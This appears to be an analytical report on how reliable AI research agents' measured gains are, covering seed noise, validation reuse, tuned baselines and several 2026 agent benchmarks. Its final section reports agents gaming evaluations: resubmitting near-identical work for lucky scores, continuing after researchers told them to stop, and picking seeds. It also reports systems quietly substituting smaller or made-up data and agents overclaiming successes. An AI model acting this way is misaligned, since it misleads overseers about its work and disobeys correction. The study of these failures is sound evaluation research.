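| 39% | 91% | 50% | 51% |

The top and bottom rows come from Hu and Tang's experiments. On one task, 75% to 100% of the first rewrites improved on the original one-sentence instruction. Across their tasks and models, only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace, and stronger models did not do much better. A measured gain of a given size is therefore more likely to be real early in a search than late in it.

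The middle row's 10% is an assumption. Nobody has measured the rate for machine learning ideas in general, and the table shows how much the answer depends on it. The calculation also treats ideas as either working or not working, whereas real edits have effects of every size, including negative ones. Hu and Tang calculate that an edit whose true effect is a loss of one standard deviation of the noise passes a keep-if-better test about one time in six. When it passes, it is logged as a gain, averaging about half a standard deviation, even though it made the model worse.

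Even when an accepted edit really helps, its measured gain is too large on average, because lucky runs make acceptance more likely. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In a simulated contest, Zanolini and Le added up the gains measured in the runs that had decided acceptance, and the total was more than twice the true progress. Measuring the accepted edit again on fresh runs removes the bias, because those runs played no part in the selection.

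### Was the autoresearch gain luck?

The course page *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* reports an overnight run in which the agent lowered the validation score from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte, a gain of 0.0282, in 126 experiments on one H100 graphics processor. If all 126 edits were useless, the best would still appear to beat the starting score by about 2.59 s on average, where s is the standard deviation of the noise in the score. For luck alone to produce the whole gain, s would have to be about $0.0282/2.59$, or 0.011 bits per byte.

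Gao and colleagues measured seed noise on this task using seven pairs of runs with different seeds, and found a standard deviation of 0.001. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* provides an independent check from a nanoGPT speedrun experiment. Agents could claim a record only if the average loss of eight runs beat 3.27859 instead of the official 3.28, a margin that would occur by chance about once in a thousand attempts. This implies that the noise in a single run's loss is about 0.0013, or roughly 0.0004 bits per byte if each token averages four to five bytes, as is usual for English. The speedrun model trains for longer, so its noise should be slightly lower.

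Zanolini and Le found much more noise on their Apple computer.

| Source of the noise estimate | Noise of one run, bits per byte | Expected lead of the best of 126 useless edits |
|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect, converted from loss | 0.0004 | 0.001 |
| Gao and colleagues | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Needed to explain the whole gain | 0.011 | 0.028 |
| Zanolini and Le, unchanged recipe | 0.016 | 0.042 |
| Zanolini and Le, pooled over eight recipes | 0.038 | 0.098 |

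With the noise that Gao and colleagues measured, luck accounts for about a tenth of the reported gain. Seven pairs of runs are enough to estimate a standard deviation only to within a factor of about two, but even if the true value were double the estimate, luck would account for less than a fifth of the gain.

Experiments by Ferreira and colleagues suggest the same thing. One of their agents could change only 14 hyperparameters and hardly strayed from the starting configuration. It ran about 289 trials in each search, and its best score averaged 0.9904, an improvement of 0.0006 on the starting score of about 0.991. If those trials had been roughly as good as the starting configuration, noise of 0.011 would have improved the best score by about 0.03.

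So the agent did find a better configuration, at least for five minutes of training and that validation text. But not every kept edit necessarily helped. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,s$, or 0.0014, so an edit needs a measured gain of about 0.003 to stand clearly above the noise. The gains of all the kept edits add up to 0.0282, so at most nine of them can have gains that large. Any edits with smaller gains could be real improvements or luck, and a reader can't tell which from the log.

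If two versions use the same seed and the edit leaves the starting weights unchanged, their results can share some random variation, so the noise in their difference may be smaller than 0.0014. An edit that adds a layer changes the starting weights, so it doesn't get this reduction. Thomas trained the same small language model twice with the same seed, on different rented machines more than a month apart, and the weights matched bit for bit. But the speedrun agents found that repeating a run with the same seed still changed the loss a little, though much less than changing the seed did.

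The Apple figures come from a loop with the same rules, but 126 useless edits there would be expected to show a larger gain than Karpathy's agent reported. On that machine, five minutes allowed only 20 updates to the model's weights, so every run stopped while the score was still falling steeply. Real effects were larger too. Halving the model's depth setting improved the score by 0.353, about nine times the pooled noise, so it clearly worked. Doubling one learning rate worsened the score by 0.002, which the experiment could not distinguish from zero. A gain of 0.01 would be convincing on the H100 but well within the noise on the Apple machine, so a reported gain means little without a noise measurement from the same set-up.

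### Noisier kinds of training

Training a small language model from scratch, with enough steps, is one of the less noisy tasks in machine learning. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) trains a tiny model with five seeds and gets an average perplexity of 13.85, with a standard deviation of 0.046, or 0.3% of the average. The run used for that model's main result was the worst of the five.

Thomas also had an unlucky baseline run, and there it mattered more. The run had a loss of 3.692. Two more baseline runs with new seeds had losses of 3.673 and 3.654, so changing the seed alone gave gains of 0.018 and 0.038. Six changes had seemed to help, but three of them gave gains between 0.013 and 0.023. Every change had been compared with the same unlucky run, which made them all look better than they were. Against the average of the three baseline runs, two of those three small gains disappear and the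 other shrinks to 0.004. The largest gain, 0.09 from a better learning-rate schedule, is still 0.07.

Averaging over seeds isn't the right correction for every change. Some of Thomas's changes kept the original baseline's starting weights, and repeated runs from those weights varied by only about 0.009, so the original comparison was fairer for those changes than it looks.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose, can be far noisier. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. They compared several data sets and training recipes, and spent weeks building five new collections of text because accuracy was not improving. Then they retrained one configuration with three seeds and got 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest results was larger than every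 effect of data or recipe they had been trying to interpret.

Two of those three runs scored nearly the same and the third collapsed, so the scores don't look like draws from a normal distribution. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, found a similar pattern when they trained an agent to operate websites. On their hardest task, a training run had about a 30% chance of landing in a failure mode. Most of the variation on that task came from the choice of training examples and from differences between supposedly identical runs, while the seed explained at most 10%. Sahu and Pandey estimate that, under comparable noise, a single-run improvement of the size usually published in their field would have the wrong sign about a third of the time.

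Occasional collapses change the best-of-$N$ calculation. Lucky runs are only slightly better than typical ones, so trying a hundred edits adds little to the best score. But if the baseline is run only once and collapses, almost every edit tried afterwards will appear to gain several points, and the first one that doesn't collapse will be credited with an improvement. Rerunning the baseline a few times would expose this and takes little compute, although a trustworthy comparison of small effects can take ten or more seeds per method.

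### Why reusing validation data makes things worse

Rerunning training with new seeds averages out seed noise, but it does not reduce the error from a finite validation set, because a version that happens to suit the examples in that set scores too high on them with every seed.

How quickly this error grows depends on whether the researcher chooses the versions in advance. With $k$ versions fixed beforehand and $n$ validation items, the worst error among them grows roughly like $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$, the same slow growth as in the best-of-$N$ formula. If each new version can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$. *The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduces a procedure for this adaptive case that limits how much each answer reveals about the held-out data, so that researchers can use the data many more times.

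Suppose 10,000 validation items have yes-or-no answers that nobody can predict, so every method's true accuracy is 50%. Someone scores 1,000 lists of random guesses on these items. The lists typically score about 50%, give or take half a point, but the best one reaches about 51.6% by luck.

The same person can do much better by using all 1,000 scores. The person reverses every list that scored below 50%, so that each list agrees with the answers slightly more often than chance, and then takes a majority vote on every item. Each list adds a little information about the answers, and the combined vote scores about 60%. It scores 50% on new items because it contains information only about the validation answers. Changing the seed would not reveal this, because the vote gets 60% every time.

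Small accidental advantages can pile up even when an agent is doing ordinary hill-climbing and not trying to extract answers, because it builds each edit on earlier edits that it kept for suiting the validation items. In Hu and Tang's main study, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on the 16 questions used for selection than on held-out questions. With 256 selection questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. They also tested two established programs for improving prompts, GEPA and MIPROv2. With 16 validation questions, GEPA's scores were too high by as much as 26 points and MIPROv2's by as much as 7.

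The overstatement grew more slowly as the search continued. With 16 questions, the measured gain of an instruction accepted in the first round was 9.1 points too high on average. For instructions that replaced an earlier winner, it was 5.2 points too high, about half of what the model for fresh questions predicts. Hu and Tang suggest that the earlier winner's luck makes it harder to beat, an effect they call lock-in. Replacing the questions in every round would remove that obstacle, but in the one small experiment where they tried it, the final result was no better.

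### Does the human record on benchmark reuse apply to agents?

Human researchers have reused the same test sets for years, and the damage has been smaller than the theory allows. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) collected new test images for two of the most heavily used image benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on one benchmark and 11 to 14 on the other. The team concluded that the new images were probably a little harder. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test images, the later models should have lost the most, but the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old images corresponded to more than a point on the new ones.

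*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined more than a hundred machine learning competitions on the website Kaggle. Competitors see their scores on one part of the test data throughout the contest, while a hidden part decides the final ranking. The two sets of scores mostly agreed, even though competitors had submitted many entries and adjusted them to the visible scores.

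This is good evidence that the $\sqrt{k/n}$ warning describes a worst case that ordinary research doesn't reach. Some of the reasons also apply to agents. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) showed that image models agree with one another far more than their accuracy alone would imply. Two models that give the same answer on nearly every item have few chances to differ by luck. An agent that changes one setting at a time will often produce models that are even more similar.

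The size of the test set carries over less well. ImageNet's usual test uses 50,000 images, which gives a score of around 75% a sampling error of about 0.2 points. The luckiest of 1,000 independent models would gain only about 0.6 points by chance, while real progress over the years studied exceeded 20 points. Hu and Tang's loops used between 16 and 256 questions. Their rewritten instructions changed so many answers that the error in a single comparison on 16 questions was about 4 to 11 points. On 10,000 questions it would have been below half a point. Autoresearch is closer to ImageNet because its score averages over millions of predictions. Reuse of its validation text is probably a smaller problem than seed noise.

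The human studies also addressed an easier question than whether each gain in an agent's log is real. Recht and colleagues compared finished models that other researchers had thought worth using, and whose scores often differed by several points. They did not test whether each design choice inside those models helped. A benchmark can rank such models correctly for a decade and still be unable to show whether a 0.1% gain from one edit is real.

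Kaggle also hides the answers and usually limits how many entries a team can submit each day. Competitors can therefore learn about the visible part only through their scores, and they know the hidden part will decide who wins. The basic autoresearch loop has no daily limit and no hidden part, and the validation text is on the same machine as the agent. Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed another protection, a leaderboard called the Ladder, which reveals a new score only when it clearly beats the old one.

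## Do agents beat baselines tuned with equal effort?

Seed noise explains only a small part of the overnight gain in autoresearch, so the agent did improve on the program it started from. But a conventional search with the same computing time might have improved it just as much.

A claim that AI can do research depends on whether a gain is real and, if it is, whether it comes from a new idea or from better settings for an old one.

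### Nine searches from the same starting point

Ferreira and colleagues tested nine search methods on the autoresearch task in March 2026. Every method started from Karpathy's configuration and had 24 hours of training time on one GPU, enough for about 300 five-minute trials. They ran each method three times with different seeds.

Four of the methods were conventional programs that could change only the 14 extracted hyperparameters. Random search picks values at random. The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) sorts past trials into better and worse ones, then tries values that are common among the better ones and rare among the rest. CMA-ES samples settings from a normal distribution, then shifts the distribution towards those that scored well and stretches it in directions that have improved the score. SMAC trains a small model to predict the score of an untried configuration.

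Another four relied on a language model. Two were versions of a method called LLAMBO, in which the language model predicts which settings will score well. The third was an agent that read the list of past trials and proposed new values for the 14 settings. The fourth was an agent that could rewrite the whole training script, as in the original autoresearch.

Ferreira and colleagues designed the ninth method, a hybrid called Centaur. CMA-ES runs the search, but on 30% of the trials it passes its proposal and a description of its current search distribution to a language model, which can replace the proposal. The main comparison used Qwen, an open model with 27 billion weights. The team then reran the code-editing agent and Centaur with stronger models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

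| Search method | Best score (bits per byte, lower is better) | Standard deviation over three searches | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid with Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |
| Hybrid with Qwen | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| Agent editing code, Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
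| Agent editing code, Qwen | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| Agent limited to 14 settings, Qwen | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |

The starting score was about 0.991. TPE improved it by 0.0142 with access to 14 settings, and Opus improved it by 0.0140 with access to everything. So on this task, the size of Opus's gain is no evidence that it found anything beyond good settings.

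Ferreira and colleagues conclude that Opus "still falls short of TPE", but their data can't support a ranking. The gap between the two is 0.0002, and with three searches per method, its standard error is about 0.0019. The true gap could be around 0.005 in either direction, a third of the whole gain. Confirming a true gap of 0.0002 would take roughly a thousand 24-hour searches with each method.

The conditions were not entirely even either. People chose the range of values that the conventional programs could try, which gave those programs some human knowledge. The time the language models spent thinking was not counted, which favoured the agents. But the agents could not look anything up, and the code-editing agent was instructed to prefer a small improvement from deleting code to a large one from adding complexity, whereas TPE optimised only the score.

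The hybrid's lead over TPE, 0.0029, is more promising. It is about 2.2 standard errors, which with so few searches would happen by chance about one time in ten. But the Opus hybrid was also the best of several versions. Ferreira and colleagues also varied the share of trials handled by a Qwen model with only 0.8 billion weights. With that share at 10% instead of 30%, the hybrid scored 0.9744 over two searches, almost the same as with Opus. Tuning the small model's share therefore removes most of the apparent benefit of using a far larger model, although 10% was the best of the five shares they tried.

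It is also unclear how the language model helps. In one search that the team examined closely, its proposals made up 88 of 275 trials and produced six of the 24 new best scores, a success rate of 7%, compared with 10% for the trials that CMA-ES proposed alone. The language model may help indirectly, since CMA-ES also learns from the trials it did not choose. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed an odd batch size of 61 and long-range attention in every layer. The language model changed these to 64 and short-range attention, which uses less memory, and the result was a new best score. CMA-ES has no built-in knowledge of attention or memory chips, so it could have learned this only through trial and error.

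### Who gets the good starting point?

All nine methods started from the same sensible configuration. Comparisons between language models and conventional tuners often lack this control, and a difference in starting configurations can determine which method does better.

*When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues, 2026) examined a common claim that a language model finds strong settings within a few tries because it has prior knowledge of what usually works. The study used eight tabular data sets (rows and columns, like a spreadsheet), with five seeds each. A small language model, Claude Haiku, proposed a type of classifier and its settings, received the score and proposed again. The study compared it with random search, TPE and other standard tuners.

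The language model's search began with a fixed default configuration that a person had written into the program, as in earlier systems of this kind, while random search and TPE each began with a random draw. After one evaluation, before the language model had proposed anything, its search had a validation accuracy of 88.7%, against 83.7% for random search and 86.7% for TPE. Rodrigues and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven language models from five companies, and the search's first score was the same each time.

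Over the next 11 evaluations, the language model's own proposals added 0.40 percentage points on the validation data but nothing on the held-out test data (−0.01 points). When random search received the same default, the model led by 0.20 points after two evaluations, had lost its lead by the fifth, and trailed by 0.37 points after the twelfth.

The conventional tuners did not gain much on the test data either. On seven of the eight data sets, TPE with 40 evaluations statistically tied with the language model and the untouched default. The exception was the vehicle data set, where random search reached 82.4% and the language model 73.3%, close to the default. The language model kept proposing reasonable settings near its starting point, and giving it 40 evaluations did not help.

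As with an under-tuned baseline, the competing method was at a disadvantage, but here it lacked a good first guess rather than enough trials. The result applies to small, easy problems where a default works nearly as well as anything else, and to a model that could not edit code.

A different comparison comes out strongly in favour of agents. Huai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHPOBench*, built 30 tuning tasks from public research code, covering areas such as image recognition, forecasting and reinforcement learning. Each method saw the result of a baseline run and then got five attempts to improve the settings. To save computing time, each run used about a tenth of the original training budget. If $b$ is the baseline's score, $s$ the score of the final attempt and $a$ the result published by the original researchers, the task score is

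$$\frac{s-b}{a-b},$$

limited to the range from −1 to 1. A method that merely matches the baseline gets 0, and one that reaches the published result gets 1.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.407 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 0.305. The best conventional tuner, a variant of BOHB, averaged 0.018, while random search averaged −0.034 and TPE averaged −0.113. Sonnet beat the baseline on 23 of the 30 tasks.

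However, the scoring rule puts the conventional tuners at a disadvantage because it counts the last attempt instead of the best one. Nobody uses random search that way, because its last attempt is just another random draw. If every method had kept its best run, with the baseline among the candidates, no score could have been negative. Five attempts are also very few for a method that learns from its own trials. Rodrigues and colleagues note that the usual version of TPE makes ten random trials before it starts using its statistical model. With that default, all five of TPE's attempts in AgentHPOBench would have been random.

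The agents also had more information, because they could read the training logs and a description of the task, while the conventional tuners saw only settings and scores. This fairly reflects what agents can do in practice, but the comparison does not isolate skill at choosing settings. To test the value of feedback, Huai and colleagues ran one open model, Qwen3-32B, without showing it the results of its attempts. Its score fell from 0.148 to 0.052, so about a third of its gain came from information it had before it saw any result except the baseline's.

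The number of trials helps reconcile the studies. Prior knowledge helps most when each experiment takes a lot of time or compute and only a handful are possible. With 300 quick trials, TPE can learn the same things from the scores. A researcher whose training runs take a week should probably ask an agent for the next five configurations, while one whose runs take five minutes loses little by using TPE.

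### Twenty published baselines

*Automating ML for Science* tested agents on AGENT4SCI, a collection of 20 published benchmarks from 11 sciences. The agents could replace the model or the training objective as well as change hyperparameters. The baselines were the reproduced methods, and the test data stayed hidden.

In the main results, published in October 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 improved on the reproduced baseline by 10.4% on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 9.6%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 6.8% and OpenAI's Codex 4.4%. Two benchmarks account for much of these averages. Opus gained 64.4% on PFDelta, which covers electricity grids, and 46.4% on Mars-Bench, which covers images of Mars. Its median gain over all 20 benchmarks was 5.6%.

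The researchers also report that agents improved every benchmark. That statement takes the best of four agents on each one. No single agent improved all 20:

| Agent | Better than baseline | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 1 | 5 |

Taking the best of four agents makes the claim much weaker than it sounds. Suppose the agents' changes did nothing and each result was equally likely to fall above or below the baseline. At least one of the four agents would then beat the baseline on a given benchmark with probability 15/16, and all 20 benchmarks would show an improvement with probability $(15/16)^{20}$, or 28%.

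The individual records are much better evidence. An agent with a 50% chance of beating each baseline would beat 18 or more of 20 about once in 5,000 tries, and Opus did so in its own 20 comparisons. The 80 results are not all independent, because an unlucky baseline run makes every agent compared with it look better. But nearly all 20 baselines would have to be unlucky to explain the records of Opus and Sonnet.

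A second check compares the agents with the scores published in the original papers, in case the reproduced baselines were too weak. The best agent beat the published score on all 20 benchmarks. This check is rough, since the reproduced set-up differed noticeably from the original on six of them. It does change some smaller results. On ATAT, a benchmark for classifying astronomical objects whose brightness changes, Opus scored 83.47, which is above the reproduced baseline of 82.79 but just below the published score of 83.50.

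The researchers also ran Opus three more times on six benchmarks. On four, the gains stayed within about a point or two of the first result. On ATAT, the four runs gave gains of 0.8%, 0.5%, 0.9% and −0.3%, so the real gain could easily be zero. On PFDelta, the gains varied widely (64.4%, 65.3%, 32.5% and 29.4%), but the agent clearly improved the method.

Most of the larger gains hold on hidden data against a baseline that people had checked. The small gains are doubtful individually. On three benchmarks, even the best of the four agents gained less than 2%, and ATAT shows how much of such a gain can come from picking the luckiest agent.

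### When agents rebuild the baseline

People put substantial work into the AGENT4SCI baselines. An agent working alone often has to set up the baseline itself, and any mistake that lowers the baseline's score raises the apparent gain of the new method.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents can reproduce a published result. The study chose one number from each of 100 recent papers, gave four agents the paper and any released materials, and had another language model check the logs and outputs. The best agent's rate in each condition was 41% when the code, data and trained model had been released, 27% when there was no trained model, and 15% when the agents had to write the code themselves.

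The most common error, found in 63 of the 400 runs, was implementing the method from the paper's description without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In another 38, the agent measured the wrong released model or file. When a software package would not install, one agent wrote its own version and never tested whether it behaved like the original.

An agent that makes these mistakes on a baseline may not notice, because the program still runs and prints a plausible score. The agent also has little reason to look for the bug, since the experiment seems to have worked. The three versions of TRPO that Henderson and colleagues compared show that human programmers can cause even larger differences in score.

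The successful runs suggest that using the original authors' program is a simple defence. At least 58 of the 73 did so, compared with 160 of 299 failed runs. When successful agents had to rebuild something, they also compared it with a number in the paper before spending much computing time on it. Lack of compute was rarely the obstacle, as failed runs used an average of 29% of their allowance.

The best current systems would probably do better than these rates suggest. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, and ran each agent only once per paper. Some of the 76 runs that followed the right procedure but missed the published number may have had an unlucky seed. The agents were also unreliable judges of their own results, claiming 128 successes when the checks confirmed 73.

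### From one run in fifteen to 84%

Reported success rates for research agents rose steeply during 2026. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five papers that had won recognition at major conferences in 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code. It kept the older baselines, which each paper's own team had written and tuned. An agent running on GPT-5 then had up to 24 hours on one graphics processor to invent something better. It beat the baselines in one of 15 runs, by 11.5%.

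In that run the agent also beat the method that the original researchers had proposed. It failed in the other 14 runs, mostly for practical reasons. It mismanaged its time, struggled to run experiments in parallel and stuck with weak ideas. On average it produced valid results for only 26.5% of the parts of a task. Two newer agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, were similarly unreliable.

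Later in the year, Lu, Konan and Liu (2026) reported far higher rates in *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*. Their system, Scientist World, uses agents to turn papers into research tasks, and its first release contains 1,000 tasks. They tested models including Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on ten of these tasks. Agents that could see the paper's method and had to improve it succeeded in 84% of attempts, while agents that saw only the problem and had to invent a method beat the paper's method in 74%.

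The second figure is the fairer comparison with ResearchGym's one in 15, because in both cases the agent had to invent a method without seeing the authors' solution. Scientist World was harder in one respect, because its agents had to beat the paper's own method, not just the older baselines. With only 15 runs, ResearchGym's true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 32%, but even 32% is far below 74%.

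Better models and the choice of tasks surely each account for part of the difference. Lu and colleagues selected papers that need little computing power, then tested agents on ten of the less demanding ones. The agents that built the tasks could also shrink the experiments. One task, for example, trains on 50 image categories from ImageNet, which normally has 1,000. An agent can finish many more experiments on a task like that, and unfinished work was the main problem in ResearchGym.

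Shrinking an experiment can also weaken the baseline. The original researchers chose their settings for the full-sized version, and the best learning rate for a large data set is often wrong for a small one. An agent might then beat the baseline just by retuning the method for the smaller task. The rules of Scientist World can fix the model size, data and computing budget so that an agent can't win by scaling up, but a better learning rate could still count as progress.

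No person checked the rebuilt methods. Lu and colleagues report that 99% of them came within a margin of the original paper's results, according to the agents that built and verified the tasks. This figure is hard to interpret for experiments that the agents had shrunk, because the original paper contains no score for the smaller version. To be accepted, a rebuilt method had to reproduce the direction of the original paper's main result, which a badly tuned version could do.

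AGENT4SCI is useful evidence because people verified its baselines. Its four agents beat the baseline in 67 of 80 results, or 84%. The rate in Scientist World was also 84%, on different tasks and with different models. The exact match is a coincidence, but it makes the Scientist World rate easier to believe. By late 2026, it had become normal for a good agent to beat a published method on a small or medium-sized task.

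### Better settings, known techniques or new ideas?

If a gain is real, the next question is how much of it ordinary tuning would have achieved. AGENT4SCI ran this control on the six benchmarks that had repeated runs. Opus had the same 12 hours and eight processors, but could use them only to run random search and TPE over the existing settings. It could not change the model's structure or the training objective.

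| Benchmark | Had the original authors tuned the baseline? | Average gain, unrestricted | Gain from tuning only | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT (astronomy) | Yes | 0.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| DART-Eval (DNA) | No | 6.1% | 2.7% | 44% |
| TIDMAD (dark matter) | No | 7.5% | 3.5% | 47% |
| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | Yes | 11.6% | 1.4% | 12% |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | Yes | 45.9% | 4.3% | 9% |
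| PFDelta (electricity grids) | Yes | 47.9% | 4.6% | 10% |

Tuning the baselines recovered nearly half of the gain on the two benchmarks where the original authors had used fixed settings, and about a tenth on three of the four where they had already tuned. The gain on the fourth, ATAT, is too small to divide this way. We would expect this pattern if agents find whatever improvements the original authors had not already made. Ten of the 20 baselines in AGENT4SCI had fixed settings, so tuning may explain a good part of the gains on those ten.

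Poor tuning cannot be the whole explanation, though. Opus's median gain was about 6% on both the tuned and untuned baselines. If poor tuning had been the main source of its gains, the untuned baselines should have been much easier to beat.

Ferreira and colleagues, by contrast, found that a conventional tuner matched the agent completely. The results differ partly because the teams counted different things as settings. Ferreira's 14 hyperparameters included the number of layers and the attention pattern, which the AGENT4SCI control would have treated as part of the model's structure and left fixed. The starting points also differed. Karpathy's script was an up-to-date program for one of the most heavily studied tasks in machine learning, while a benchmark in ecology or planetary science may use a model that machine learning specialists would quickly replace.

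One task in Mars-Bench is to find small volcanic cones in photographs. Opus replaced the baseline's detector, RetinaNet, with Faster R-CNN, and the score rose from 16.5 to 30.4. The gain is large, it appeared in all four runs, and tuning the baseline would not have produced it. But Faster R-CNN dates from 2015, two years before RetinaNet. Rather than coming up with a new idea, Opus tried an older standard method that Mars-Bench could have included among its baselines.

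The researchers describe most of the gains as engineering tricks, such as larger models, different learning-rate schedules and extra training data made by altering existing examples. The agents often rated these changes more highly, and Claude repeatedly presented the cosine learning-rate schedule, which has been standard for years, as a creative breakthrough.

Some of the tricks would fail a strict fair comparison. On CarbonGlobe, where the task is to predict how much carbon forests store, Opus trained 14 copies of a model and combined their predictions. This reduced the error by 14.7%, but training took about 49 processor-hours, compared with 4.5 for one run of the baseline. Combining several copies of a model usually helps, and the baseline was a single model. In another run, the researchers gave Opus extra instructions to read the literature and try bolder ideas. It combined eight copies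 of a different network design, which reduced the error by 35.3% with less than six processor-hours of training. That is close to the baseline's 4.5, although the baseline was still a single model.

The instructions raised Opus's average gain across all 20 benchmarks from 10.4% to 20.1%. The researchers wrote the instructions after studying the agents' failures on the same benchmarks, so the effect may be smaller on other benchmarks.

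Opus came closest to a scientific idea on PFDelta. The task is to predict the voltages in an electricity grid, and the score measures how far the predictions violate the laws that govern the flow of power. In its best runs without the extra instructions, Opus added a version of this measure to the training objective, so the network was trained to satisfy the physical laws as well as to imitate the examples. It thought of this in two of four runs, which is why the gains vary so much. With the instructions, it made the physical laws the main objective and then used the network's answer as the starting point for solving the power equations directly. The error fell by 91%. Engineers have trained networks on physical equations for years, but the agent had to recognise that the technique applied here, and no search over the existing settings would have found it.

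## Do agents select on seeds, noise or test data?

Any loop that keeps the highest of many scores selects partly on luck, even if nobody intends it to. Some agents also work out that a score is noisy and deliberately resubmit nearly the same work until the score comes out high. This is evaluation gaming, because the score rises without a change in the method.

Researchers often can't determine an agent's intent from scores alone, so they infer it from the agent's stated reasons, from code whose only possible purpose is to game the score, or from instructions the agent disobeyed. None of this evidence is conclusive, because an agent may misstate its reasons, and an agent that games a score may be doing what its instructions asked.

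### Resubmitting for a lucky score

Arcadia Impact, whose alignment team runs groups of research agents, described three cases in *automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026). In each run, four to six Claude agents work on the same task, typically for about 16 hours, and submit a couple of hundred entries. The system scores every entry on data the agents can't see and posts the result on a shared leaderboard. Arcadia calls this data held-out, but it works as a validation set because the agents get a score back for each entry.

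In the first case, the agents had to teach a model made-up concepts, each a bundle of properties such as a colour, an animal and a shape. The best score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought all the agents had done valuable work. The team then ran what it calls check-ins. It copied an agent's conversation partway through the run and asked the copy what its goal was and whether it would behave differently without the competition.

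One agent decided that the score was mostly noise and spent more than ten entries in a row on near-identical configurations. It explained that it was "sampling distinct configs in that band as independent draws" because the final ranking would use its highest score. It said it would have stopped much earlier without the competition.

This is clear evidence of deliberate selection on noise. The question about competition may have prompted the agent to blame the leaderboard, but the log already contained the series of near-identical entries. Another agent dismissed the public practice score as uninformative and worked directly from its scores on the hidden data. Arcadia judged that these episodes did not spoil the whole run.

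The third case went much worse. The agents had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were absorbing their opinions from Claude, and language models graded the drafts. The agents soon discovered that the same text could score 5.75 on one attempt and 3.0 on another. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed because all the agents were resubmitting it, hoping for a better grade.

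The researchers told the agents to stop and try something new, changed how the grades were weighted, and supplied a draft that a person was writing. Each time, the agents went back to resubmitting. They disobeyed the new instructions but followed the original one to maximise the score. Arcadia also warns that asking for evidence on only one side may have suggested to the agents that misrepresentation was acceptable.

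A repeat with Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Claude Fable 5, and with no interventions, had the same outcome. Anthropic has since replaced both models with newer versions.

In the remaining case, the agents were looking for a way to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. Their score reached its maximum almost at once, so they designed harder tests for themselves and found a method that worked. The same thing happened when Arcadia repeated the run. Arcadia concludes that its agents do their best research when they are not trying to raise a score, but a single task, even run twice, is weak evidence for that.

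Telling an agent about a hidden test set may not stop it from selecting on seeds. A commenter on Arcadia's post had asked a Claude Fable model to write a program that redraws pictures as polygons. The agent could see its scores on a hidden validation set and was told twice that the real goal was a separate test set. Its last 13 submissions were still variations of one algorithm with different random seeds. The commenter had also required 20 submissions, so the agent may have been filling a quota after running out of ideas. Anthropic's research agents have also picked seeds.

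### How two AI scientist systems choose results

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) reports controlled experiments on Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that take a project from an idea to a finished paper. Unlike case studies, such experiments can show what caused a fault. They tested for four suspected faults: choosing easy benchmarks, using test data during development, reporting only the flattering metric, and choosing which results to report by their test scores.

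A model might already have seen the answers to any public benchmark, so Luo and colleagues invented a task. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether it is accepted. The rule might require exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol.

To check whether a system had used the test data, they flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had looked at the test labels. They found no case of this in 20 runs of each system.

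However, four runs of The AI Scientist v2 reported suspiciously high scores, between 97% and 100%. The system had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with examples it had made up, and the finished papers did not always mention the change. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs. Luo and colleagues think the systems' internal feedback favours quick routes to a high score. A paper that omits the change misleads its readers whatever the cause, but these runs are not evidence that the systems set out to cheat.

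To test for selective reporting, Luo and colleagues gave Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 two equally valid metrics, one weighted towards examples with many shapes and the other towards examples with many colours. They then corrupted the test labels so that one metric came out lower. A dishonest system would report only the higher one. When the instructions listed the shape metric first, Agent Laboratory reported it alone in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was lower. When the colour metric came first, Agent Laboratory usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both, but sometimes substituted a metric of its own. These choices were arbitrary, and Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system chose metrics to make its results look better.

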